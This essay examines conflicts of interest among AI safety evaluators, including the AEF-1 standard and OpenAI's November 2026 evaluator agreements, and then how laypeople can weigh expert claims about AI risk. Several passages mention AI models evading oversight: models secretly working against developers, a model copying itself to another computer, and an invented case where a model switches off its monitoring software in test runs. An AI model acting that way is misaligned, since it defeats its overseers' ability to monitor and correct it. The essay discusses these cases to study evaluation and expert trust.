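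An evaluator needs enough access and resources to do the job. SecureBio asks for the version of a model that the company plans to release, and for another version without safety filters, to see what the model could do if someone got around the filters. If the company provides too little access or too few resources, SecureBio says so in its public report.

To limit conflicts of interest, section 2.2 of the standard requires that the company whose system is under test "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts, including any stake that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. SecureBio accepts money from some companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results.

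Evaluators must also keep control of their methods and analysis. SecureBio shows companies its reports before publication so that they can point out confidential information, but it writes the conclusions itself, and companies cannot delete a result because it makes them look bad. Under the transparency condition, SecureBio reports which tests it ran, the tools and settings it used, and the results. It withholds details that could help someone cause harm, and says whether any deletion materially affects its conclusions.

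These conditions improve on common practice. *Audit Cards*, a 2025 paper by other researchers, reviewed existing evaluation reports and found that most left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. But the people who wrote AEF-1 will also be judged by it. SecureBio helped to develop the standard, and METR has said that its staff contributed too. This is normal in a young profession, but it gives outsiders a reason to look for what the standard leaves out.

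### Bak-Coleman's objections

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that AEF-1, a 19-page standard, was much longer than many medical journals' policies and easier to get around. He examined it in December, after people involved in the project responded to his earlier criticism by pointing him to it.

His clearest example is a checklist question about whether staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left OpenAI last month, finished a consulting contract last week or has an unsigned job offer from the company could truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

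Bak-Coleman describes three cases of evaluators with ties to the companies they evaluated. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and was credited on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his recent job there. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its safety document for GPT-4o before he co-wrote a Transluce report that tested the same model. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic before its stock market debut was discussing a job with the company, yet METR correctly recorded that nobody worked for both organizations.

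None of these ties was secret. Bak-Coleman found the first two on the researchers' own websites and the job talks in the disclosures section of METR's assessment. METR therefore told readers more than the checklist required, though anyone who read only the checklist would not have known about the talks. The talks still matter, because someone hoping to join a company has a reason to be gentle with it.

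The checklist also has a gap around personal relationships. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, then starts an evaluator with money from their father, an investor in the company. No specific question in the checklist would reveal the sister's shares or the father's investment. Real relationships are often less direct. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. That answers the charge that he was on the board during the investigation, but a reader might also want to know when he and OpenAI began discussing the appointment.

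Competitors could also use an evaluator against each other. Section 2.2 bars control by the company under test, so it would not by itself stop Anthropic from controlling an organisation that evaluates OpenAI. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an evaluator the next year. If Anthropic still has the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1. Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. For comparison, he cites American heart-disease guidelines, whose panel members may join a discussion if they have ties to a competing company but may not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

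He also objects that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The donors have invested in Anthropic, so this concern is more than theoretical. Finally, he worries that a company can punish a critical evaluator by not inviting it back, which disclosure forms cannot prevent.

The evaluator METR has published a finding that Anthropic would not like and kept its access. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that one kind of catastrophic risk was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR's *Updates* lists that review in May and two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October and November. This one case can't show what would happen after a finding that threatened to delay a valuable product, or how many milder criticisms evaluators have left out.

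METR's own conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, could catch many of the ties that AEF-1's checklist misses. Staff must write down the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust" in the assessment after reading them. Under this test, staff would have reason to consider both job talks and a sister's shares. Its weakness is that staff have to imagine the reasonable person's reaction, and because they know and like their colleagues, they may think that everyone else would trust them too.

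### Who pays the evaluator

Evaluators disagree about whether to take money from the companies they test. METR does not, but Apollo Research does. Apollo says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks clients for a fair market price, refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company.

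An evaluator that charges AI companies may hope for more work from them, even if no single payment depends on a result. One that depends on donors may want to please donors who already fear AI or own shares in AI companies. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for the companies to pay into a common fund, starting with money from the founding members of their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum. This would make it harder for one company to reward a lenient evaluator. Evidence from the drug committees suggests that the fund might reduce favouritism, but only towards individual companies. If the trade body also chose which evaluators to fund, the industry could still avoid the ones it found too strict.

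### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi describes the terms, which differ a good deal.

| Assessor | Task | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, after OpenAI has removed confidential information |
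| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success | Its findings, after OpenAI has removed confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Lessons as the work continues, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

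Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically difficult to provide, poses a security risk or is protected as intellectual property, but it agreed not to hide anything merely because it was unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may also delete confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, and Apollo can then explain how the deletions limit what readers can judge. This is much better than letting a company delete whatever it likes, but readers could still get a conclusion with little of the evidence for it, and would then have to rely on Apollo's word.

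The rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says her team skipped a safety test. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and no document proves it, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined to confirm some information, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives a company that wants to hide a problem a reason to keep it out of writing.

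OpenAI chooses which employees the evaluators may speak to freely, and it gives no evaluator access to its internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, asked in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) what kind of "employee" could talk about company matters only with approved colleagues. Tomek Korbak, one of three employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back. Korbak has his own dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms do fall short of the promise, as anyone can check by comparing the two.

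OpenAI answered that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. The company also links the agreements to the White House accord it signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the accord as a commitment to "independent assessments of our safety controls". OpenAI may well be meeting that lower standard.

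What an evaluator examines may matter more than whether it can publish its findings. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour and wanted to analyse incidents inside the company. thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A company can let an evaluator report freely on one training run and still avoid questions about everything else. Four favourable reports would be evidence about the subjects they covered, but very little evidence about whether OpenAI is a careful company.

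Goodfire's ties to AI companies are hard to classify. It has taken money from Anthropic, and its work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's benefit. But according to a report cited by thezvi, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. If that is right, its owners gave up a great deal of money to stay separate from OpenAI, though they may also have expected to earn more later.

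### The government's own testing centre

A government laboratory could avoid some of these problems, since it doesn't need an AI company's money. The US Commerce Department has one, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which has no connection with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

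Critics fear that the White House will play down dangerous findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that it has altered any findings, but the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began to ask why. The director hired in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British equivalent's.

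Some people think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more money and influence, and they may be right. An agency can also report to political leaders and still test honestly. The centre's honesty would be easier to believe in if it published its methods and results, because outsiders could then compare them with other evaluators' work. In August, the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) made a similar complaint about the White House's voluntary testing framework, because the government reportedly planned to keep the criteria and participants secret. Cato usually opposes regulation, while most safety advocates want more of it, so its support for openness doesn't come from a shared fear of AI.

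A different president who wanted to restrict AI could instead press the centre to exaggerate a danger, and secrecy would make that just as hard to detect. Rules for a testing centre should therefore protect it from whoever is in power. It would help to give the director a fixed term and to require the centre to publish results by a set date, except for details useful to attackers.

### What strict exclusion would cost

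The simplest way to deal with conflicts of interest is to exclude everyone who has one. In AI this would rule out many of the best-qualified people, because Fortune (2026) is probably right that most expertise in the safety of the most advanced models is inside the companies that build them. People who have trained such a model know where problems tend to hide and which records to ask for. AI companies and safety officials made a similar point to Curi, and although they have an interest in saying so, they are right that the field has always been small and that former company staff are well suited to evaluating models.

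Evaluating AI models is difficult even for experienced people. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about how a model will behave in other settings. An evaluator with no ties to the industry could be impartial and still miss a problem.

A calculation with invented figures shows when excluding experts with conflicts of interest is worth losing their knowledge. Suppose experts estimate the percentage chance that a safeguard will fail. Company insiders know a lot, so their random errors are typically about 8 percentage points, but they share a bias that makes their estimates 10 points too low. Outsiders don't have this bias, but they know less, and their random errors are typically about 20 points. The table combines the bias and the random errors.

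| | Typical error of one person | Typical error of the average of ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 13 points | 10 points |
| Outsiders | 20 points | 6 points |

With these figures, one insider is more accurate than one outsider, but in groups of four or more, the outsiders' average is more accurate. Averaging cancels random mistakes but not a bias that everyone shares. The result depends on the outsiders making different mistakes, so adding more of them won't help if they all rely on the same misleading document from the company.

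A large panel that votes probably needs stricter conflict-of-interest rules than a small team that investigates. The UN's 40-member panel can include many people without industry ties and still cover the subject, while a team of six inside OpenAI may badly need someone who has worked at a similar company. A panel can also let insiders explain the evidence but not vote, as the heart-disease guidelines do.

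Many of Bak-Coleman's objections could be met without excluding any experts, by asking evaluators to list their employers over the past four years, their current job talks and their close relatives' stakes in AI companies. Evaluators would lose some privacy, and readers might discount an honest person's work too heavily. A job offer from the company under evaluation is different, because the evaluator could finish the evaluation before discussing the job, or leave the evaluation to a colleague.

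## Criteria for judging a speaker on a technical question

Conflict-of-interest rules help a listener only when somebody has applied them. Most people meet the AI dispute on a podcast or in a video, where one stranger says that AI may kill everyone, another says this is nonsense, and neither has filed a conflict-of-interest disclosure. Socrates raises the same problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one.

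### What a listener can go on

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) considers a layperson who must choose between two experts and has no time to become one. The layperson may have five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, qualified people's assessments of their ability (including degrees), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Listeners find it hard to judge experts by their arguments, because most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that only specialists can check them. But if one expert in a debate answers every point and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against confusing answering well with a smooth delivery, which debaters and coached witnesses can learn.

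He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only specialists can check today. His example is an eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it would happen, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can look up and check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. This method works for claims about what AI models will be able to do next year, but not for the claim that AI will cause human extinction, which nobody could check in time for the result to be useful.

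On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the analyses sponsored by non-profits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding. A layperson can't detect this by asking a second expert in the field, who has the same bias. AI safety research could have this problem, since alarming results attract donors. So could the much larger field of machine learning, most of whose members would lose money or freedom under strict limits on AI.

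In *On a Razor's Edge*, Walton (2014) would rather have laypeople question experts than decide which of them to trust. He offers six questions, shown here with examples from the AI dispute.

| Walton's question | An example about AI |
|---|---|
| How credible is the speaker as an expert? | Has she done research on AI, or only invested in it? |
| Is she an expert in the field the claim belongs to? | Does a claim about jobs come from an economist or a programmer? |
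| What exactly did she say? | Did she say that AI *will* escape human control, or that it *could*? |
| Is she personally reliable? | Has she misled people before? |
| Do other experts agree? | Do they agree on this claim, or only that AI is risky? |
| Does she have evidence? | Can she point to a test, or only to a feeling shared by her colleagues? |

Walton treats an expert's word as a reason to accept a claim until somebody raises a good doubt about it. In one of his examples, an astronomer called Bob says that Pluto is not a planet. If a critic shows that Bob is untrustworthy, listeners lose their reason to believe him, but they haven't learned that Pluto is a planet.

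A critic could also abuse the questions by asking them endlessly. Walton recognises this problem and notes that some questions defeat an argument merely by being asked, while others need evidence behind them. "What is your evidence?" seems to be the first kind. "Who is really paying you?" needs evidence behind it, because anyone can ask it about anybody.

Walton cites the philosopher Moti Mizrahi, who argues that an expert's opinion is weak support for a claim because experts are only slightly more accurate than chance. But that is an average across many fields, and accuracy varies widely between them. Astronomers can predict the return of Halley's Comet decades ahead because its motion is regular and they have seen it return before. Nobody has seen a civilisation build machines cleverer than itself, so an intelligent person could study that subject for 20 years without finding out whether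 any prediction about the outcome was right. Walton's list would be better with a seventh question about whether experts in the field can learn from their mistakes.

### Why counting experts can mislead

Goldman shows that siding with the larger group of experts can be a mistake. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A listener who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing a thousand followers, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is. Experts who sometimes disagree with each other may also add nothing. If a second expert is just as likely to agree with the first when he is wrong as when he is right, her agreement is no evidence that he is right.

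In the earlier probability example, one disinterested expert's warning raised a listener's estimate of a danger from 30% to 72%. If a second expert gives the same warning, how much the estimate should rise depends on how independent she is of the first. If she investigated separately and is equally reliable, it should rise to 94%. If she always repeats what the first expert says, it should stay at 72%. If she repeats him half the time and investigates for herself the other half, it should rise only to about 79%.

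Many AI safety researchers have read the same few books, and a handful of donors fund much of their work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently. The same is true of investors who hold stakes in the same companies and repeat one another's arguments, and of the people who accuse safety advocates of hidden agendas. Goldman compares followers to people who pass on a rumour. If ten websites all took the claim that a secret network controls AI policy from one memo, a reader should count them as one source.

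People who influence each other can still be partly independent. If a researcher reads the case for AI catastrophe, looks hard for a flaw and fails to find one, her agreement adds some evidence, because she might have found one. Goldman accepts this kind of agreement as evidence. A layperson will find it hard to tell her from someone who read the same case and just liked it. It helps if she can name parts of the argument she rejects.

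### Honesty and answers to critics

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic than Goldman about how well ordinary people can assess scientists. She thinks anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge whether scientists are trustworthy by checking their expertise, honesty and response to criticism.

She proposes judging expertise by a ladder with eight rungs. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree, scientists from other fields, scientists trained in the field and those who publish in it. Leaders who have won the field's major prizes are at the top. This works well for climate science, where people near the top agree. It can't settle the dispute about AI catastrophe, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree and are both on the top rung. The ladder also depends on publications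 and citations, but companies keep much of the work on the most advanced models secret.

Her tests of honesty are easier to apply to AI. They cover conflicts of interest, faked data, quoting people out of context, persistently misrepresenting opponents and falsely accusing them of dishonesty, so accusers can fail them too. Listeners have a reason to trust a commentator less if he repeatedly calls safety advocates paid liars and never produces evidence of a lie. The same applies to an advocate who says without evidence that every sceptic is paid by the industry.

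Anderson's most useful idea may be "dialogic irrationality", which means repeating a claim after someone has publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. In her example, an evolution denier says there are no fossils of animals in transition between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that he hasn't responded to the evidence.

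In the AI dispute, a sceptic would fail this test if he said that no model had ever tried to evade monitoring, was shown a transcript of one doing so, and kept repeating the claim. An advocate would fail it by predicting a disaster for 2027 and, once the year had passed, moving the date to 2029 without mentioning the change. But a speaker can pass the test by giving a false reply that looks like an answer. As Anderson points out, the denier could have falsely said that two of the animals in the series were reptiles.

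Some of her other warning signs work less well for AI. She is suspicious of people who take their ideas to the press before experts have reviewed them. AI companies announce results in blog posts, advocates write popular books and sceptics argue on X, so this sign would count against nearly everybody. She also marks people down for associating voluntarily with crackpots. That may be reasonable if someone publishes in a journal known for nonsense, but critics of effective altruism have used much looser associations, such as a former employer or a shared donor, to discredit people whose arguments they haven't answered.

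Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the experts agree. Experts don't agree about AI catastrophe, so on her advice laypeople should have no firm opinion about it. A legislature can't follow this advice so easily, because waiting for agreement is a choice to keep the present law in the meantime. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, observe that politics usually moves faster than scientific agreement, so politicians have to decide who counts as an expert before anyone knows who was right.

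### Four questions inside "AI risk"

"AI risk" includes at least four questions, and different people are likely to know the answer to each. People often talk about experts on AI risk as if it were one subject.

| Question | Who is most likely to know | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| What did a model do in a test? | People who ran the test or studied its records | Transcripts and repeat tests |
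| How fast will AI's capabilities grow? | People whose dated forecasts have proved accurate | Old forecasts against results |
| Could people lose control of AI? | Nobody for certain; researchers in machine learning and computer security each know part of the answer | Steps in the argument, such as whether models resist being switched off |
| What law should follow? | Lawyers, economists and regulators, on a law's effects; nobody in particular, on its aims | What similar laws have done |

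A speaker can make four different kinds of claim in a minute. An engineer might report that a model copied itself to another computer during a test, predict that models will be a hundred times more capable in three years, conclude that humanity will lose control, and call for a ban. She may have seen the test herself. Her forecast can be judged by how accurate her earlier ones were, her conclusion about control depends on an argument that others can examine, and she may know nothing about how governments enforce bans. If she is wrong about the ban, she may still be right about the test.

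Sceptics also switch between the questions. A researcher might show that today's models fail at simple planning tasks. If he then says that future models will be easy to control, he is making a forecast, which needs different evidence.

### Degrees, model-building and expertise in risk

Critics sometimes say that prominent safety advocates have no relevant degree or have never built an AI model. This is true of some of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger for more than two decades, did not attend high school or university, and Daniel Kokotajlo came to AI from philosophy. It is not true of Hinton or Yoshua Bengio. The same criticism also applies to some of the accusers, such as David Sacks, who trained as a lawyer.

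A degree is some evidence of expertise. Goldman treats it as a kind of agreement among experts, because a university awards one when its examiners are satisfied that the student has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. But a new field has few examiners, and they may not agree on what is basic. No long-established profession certifies people to judge whether humanity will lose control of AI. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone understands how models learn, which is only part of what that judgment requires.

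The sociologists of science Collins and Evans would sort speakers by what they can do rather than by their certificates. People with "contributory expertise" can add to a field's knowledge. People with "interactional expertise" can talk interestingly with contributors, and perhaps question them well, but can't do the work themselves. Everyone else has no expertise in the field, even if they are eminent in another one.

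Their main example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, where radioactive fallout from Chernobyl contaminated grazing land in 1986. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how their sheep behaved and how rainwater moved across the hills. Collins and Evans count this knowledge as contributory expertise, in some respects greater than that of the government's scientists, who were reluctant to listen. Martin Fleischmann, by contrast, was a highly qualified chemist who co-founded research on cold fusion and kept believing in it after most other scientists had rejected it.

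A missing degree doesn't show that an advocate is ignorant. But someone who has never studied for a degree or worked on AI systems needs to show expertise in another way, for instance by publishing an analysis that specialists find useful. Long experience alone isn't enough. Collins and Evans point out that someone can draw up astrological charts for years and still have nothing to contribute to a technical decision.

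Advocates reply that building models does not make someone an expert in their risks. They have a point, since a person can design an excellent ship's engine without knowing how crowds behave when the ship catches fire. But Field's survey found gaps in the knowledge of both safety researchers and other AI experts, so each group could learn from the other.

The reply is weaker if advocates use it to claim that they are the real experts. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared studying the safety of human-level AI before anyone understands such AI to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that the AI safety community, including Yampolskiy himself, has published a significant number of papers. This shows that people can do research on the subject, but not that the research is right. Littman's comparison is also less apt now than when he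 made it in 2015, because researchers can now test systems that deceive their users or break out of restricted computers, even if these are not the systems the advocates fear most.

Collins and Evans give another reason to be careful with confident outsiders. They write that "distance lends enchantment" in science, because researchers at the centre of a dispute constantly hear objections, while scientists further away read simplified accounts and become certain sooner. An investor who is sure that AI is harmless and a blogger who is sure that it will kill us may both be certain for this reason. Distance isn't a reliable test, since people at the centre can also be overconfident, but a speaker who can describe the best objection to her own view has probably spent time near the centre.

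### A procedure in six steps

A listener can combine these proposals into a procedure that takes an hour or two for an important claim. The order of the steps matters because someone who settles the claim at the second step doesn't need to investigate the speaker.

1. **State the exact claim.** "AI is dangerous" is too vague to judge. "This model helped a beginner make a toxin in a supervised test" is specific enough. If the speaker has made several claims, take them separately.
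2. **See whether you can check it without trusting the speaker.** Look for the data, the transcript or the text of the law, and for someone else who has repeated the test. An argument also needs no trust if you can follow it and know its premises to be true.
3. **Match the speaker's expertise to the claim.** Ask what she has done or seen that would let her know this, and treat fame in another field as irrelevant.
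4. **Look at her record.** Find predictions with dates, see how they turned out, and see what she said about the ones that failed. Someone who announces her own mistakes is easier to trust than someone who appears never to have made any.
5. **Weigh the interests on every side.** Include shares, salaries, donors, reputations and political loyalties. Ask which way each would push this particular claim, and look at her critics' interests too.
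6. **Look for agreement between people whose interests differ.** It counts for more if they investigated separately.

A speaker's interests come fifth because they are the easiest to find out and the easiest to overrate. A listener who starts with them may never get to the evidence. They matter most for claims that are still unsettled after the second step, when the only support is the speaker's word.

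The sixth step helps mainly when opposing sides agree. If a chip company and a campaign to pause AI agree that a test was sound, it probably was. We can learn little from their disagreement, because one of them may have a strong reason never to agree. Tobacco companies denied for decades that smoking caused cancer, so anyone who waited for their agreement would have accepted the link too late.

Some philosophers think no procedure like this can do what its supporters want. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues against Goldman's framing of the choice between experts and doubts that laypeople can reliably use it to reach a better-justified belief. This doubt seems right when the question is whether AI will end humanity, because a careful listener may finish all six steps and still not know whom to believe. It seems too pessimistic for claims about what a model did in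 a test last month, since other people can repeat the test.

### Four speakers and two questions

An invented case shows how the procedure works. An AI company has tested a new model, and four people comment on rumours that the model switched off the software monitoring it.

The company's safety lead, who owns $3 million of its shares, says this happened in 2 of 100 runs and that the company has fixed the problem. An evaluator at a non-profit funded mostly by a donor who fears AI catastrophe says it happened in 12 of his 100 runs, and he publishes the transcripts. An executive at a company that makes AI chips calls the story hype. A professor of computer science, who takes no money from industry or donors but has argued for years that people exaggerate the dangers of AI, says the evaluator's instructions practically told the model to do it.

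The technical question is how often the model switches off its monitoring when nobody has prompted it to. Anyone can read the transcripts, count the 12 runs and look at the instructions. Suppose the professor is right about the wording, and the evaluator repeats the test with neutral instructions. This time the model switches off its monitoring in 4 of 100 runs, and the evaluator publishes that result too. The difference between his 4 and the safety lead's 2 could easily be chance, so two people with different interests now roughly agree.

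The professor's long history as a sceptic hardly mattered, because she made an argument that others could check. The evaluator's donor hardly mattered either once the evaluator had published the second result. The safety lead's shares still matter a good deal when judging her claim that the company has fixed the problem, because nobody outside the company has tested the new version.

The policy question is whether the law should require a 60-day outside test before a company releases such a model. The safety lead says yes and adds that her company already tests for 40 days, so the law would delay it by only 20 days. The evaluator also says yes, because in his experience 60 days is long enough to find this kind of behaviour. The executive says no, because the delay would cut chip orders by a tenth. The professor says no, because Congress should deal with AI-assisted fraud first.

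The table ranks how much weight each speaker's word deserves, from 1 (most) to 4 (least), when a listener can't check what they say.

| Speaker | Main interest | What the model did | What the law would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety lead | Her shares | 2 | 1 |
| Donor-funded evaluator | His donor, and future work | 1 | 2 |
| Chip executive | Sales of chips | 4 | 3 |
| Academic sceptic | Her reputation as a sceptic | 3 | 4 |

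The safety lead ranks first on the law's effects because she has taken models through testing and release. She also supports a rule that would delay her own company, though a listener should find out whether it would delay her rivals more. The evaluator drops to second because compulsory testing would bring organisations like his a lot of work. That interest had little to do with how many times the model switched off its monitoring.

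The executive moves up from last place because he knows his customers' plans. His estimate of a tenth is still a forecast from someone who wants to stop the law. He could support it by showing which orders depend on release dates. His opinion would deserve much more attention if he had supported the law. The professor drops to last because she has never studied regulation. She might have come first if she had spent ten years researching how governments approve new medicines.

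These rankings are rough because they combine several claims. On chip orders alone, the executive would probably rank first. A listener who used one overall score for each speaker on every subject would get some of these questions wrong.

### Where moral and political views belong

None of the four has special authority on whether the law would be worth its costs. Suppose everybody agreed that the law would cost $10 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance of an accident that kills a million people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It would save an average of 500 lives a year, at $20 million each. Even so, some voters would think this a good use of money and others would rather spend it on hospitals. If the accident could do permanent damage, someone who also cares about future generations might pay far more.

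Collins and Evans want to keep technical advice separate from political choices, in which scientists have the same rights as any other citizen. Anderson agrees that scientists have no special expertise in value judgements, and adds that the public may criticise a theory for leaving out certain values or including bad ones.

Technical claims can't be fully separated from values, because values affect how much evidence is enough. An engineer who calls a safeguard "reliable" when it fails once in 1,000 attempts is also judging how bad a failure would be. That rate would be excellent for a spam filter but alarming for a system meant to refuse to help people make a virus. When experts say there is "not enough evidence" to act, a listener should ask what they think would happen if they were wrong, since people who agree on the evidence may still disagree about which mistake would be worse.

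Moral and political views are irrelevant to what a model did in a test. Whether an evaluator is a vegan, a Republican or a committed longtermist doesn't change the fact that the model switched off its monitoring in four runs. Such views can be relevant when someone is helping to write a law. For instance, the September memo refers to civil rights for "digital minds", and that view would matter if someone who held it were helping to write a law on the legal status of AI.

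Politics can matter indirectly when listeners have only a speaker's word, because people tend to notice and repeat results that suit their side. That is a reason to count political loyalty among the interests in the fifth step, for sceptics and accusers as much as for advocates. It is not a reason to prefer speakers who share our politics, although people in government sometimes do something similar. In a study Walton describes, Australian civil servants, ministers and their advisers said they chose researchers to consult for their competence, integrity and "commitment to the policy reform agenda". Someone with that commitment may be very helpful in carrying out a reform but is a poor choice to ask whether it is needed.
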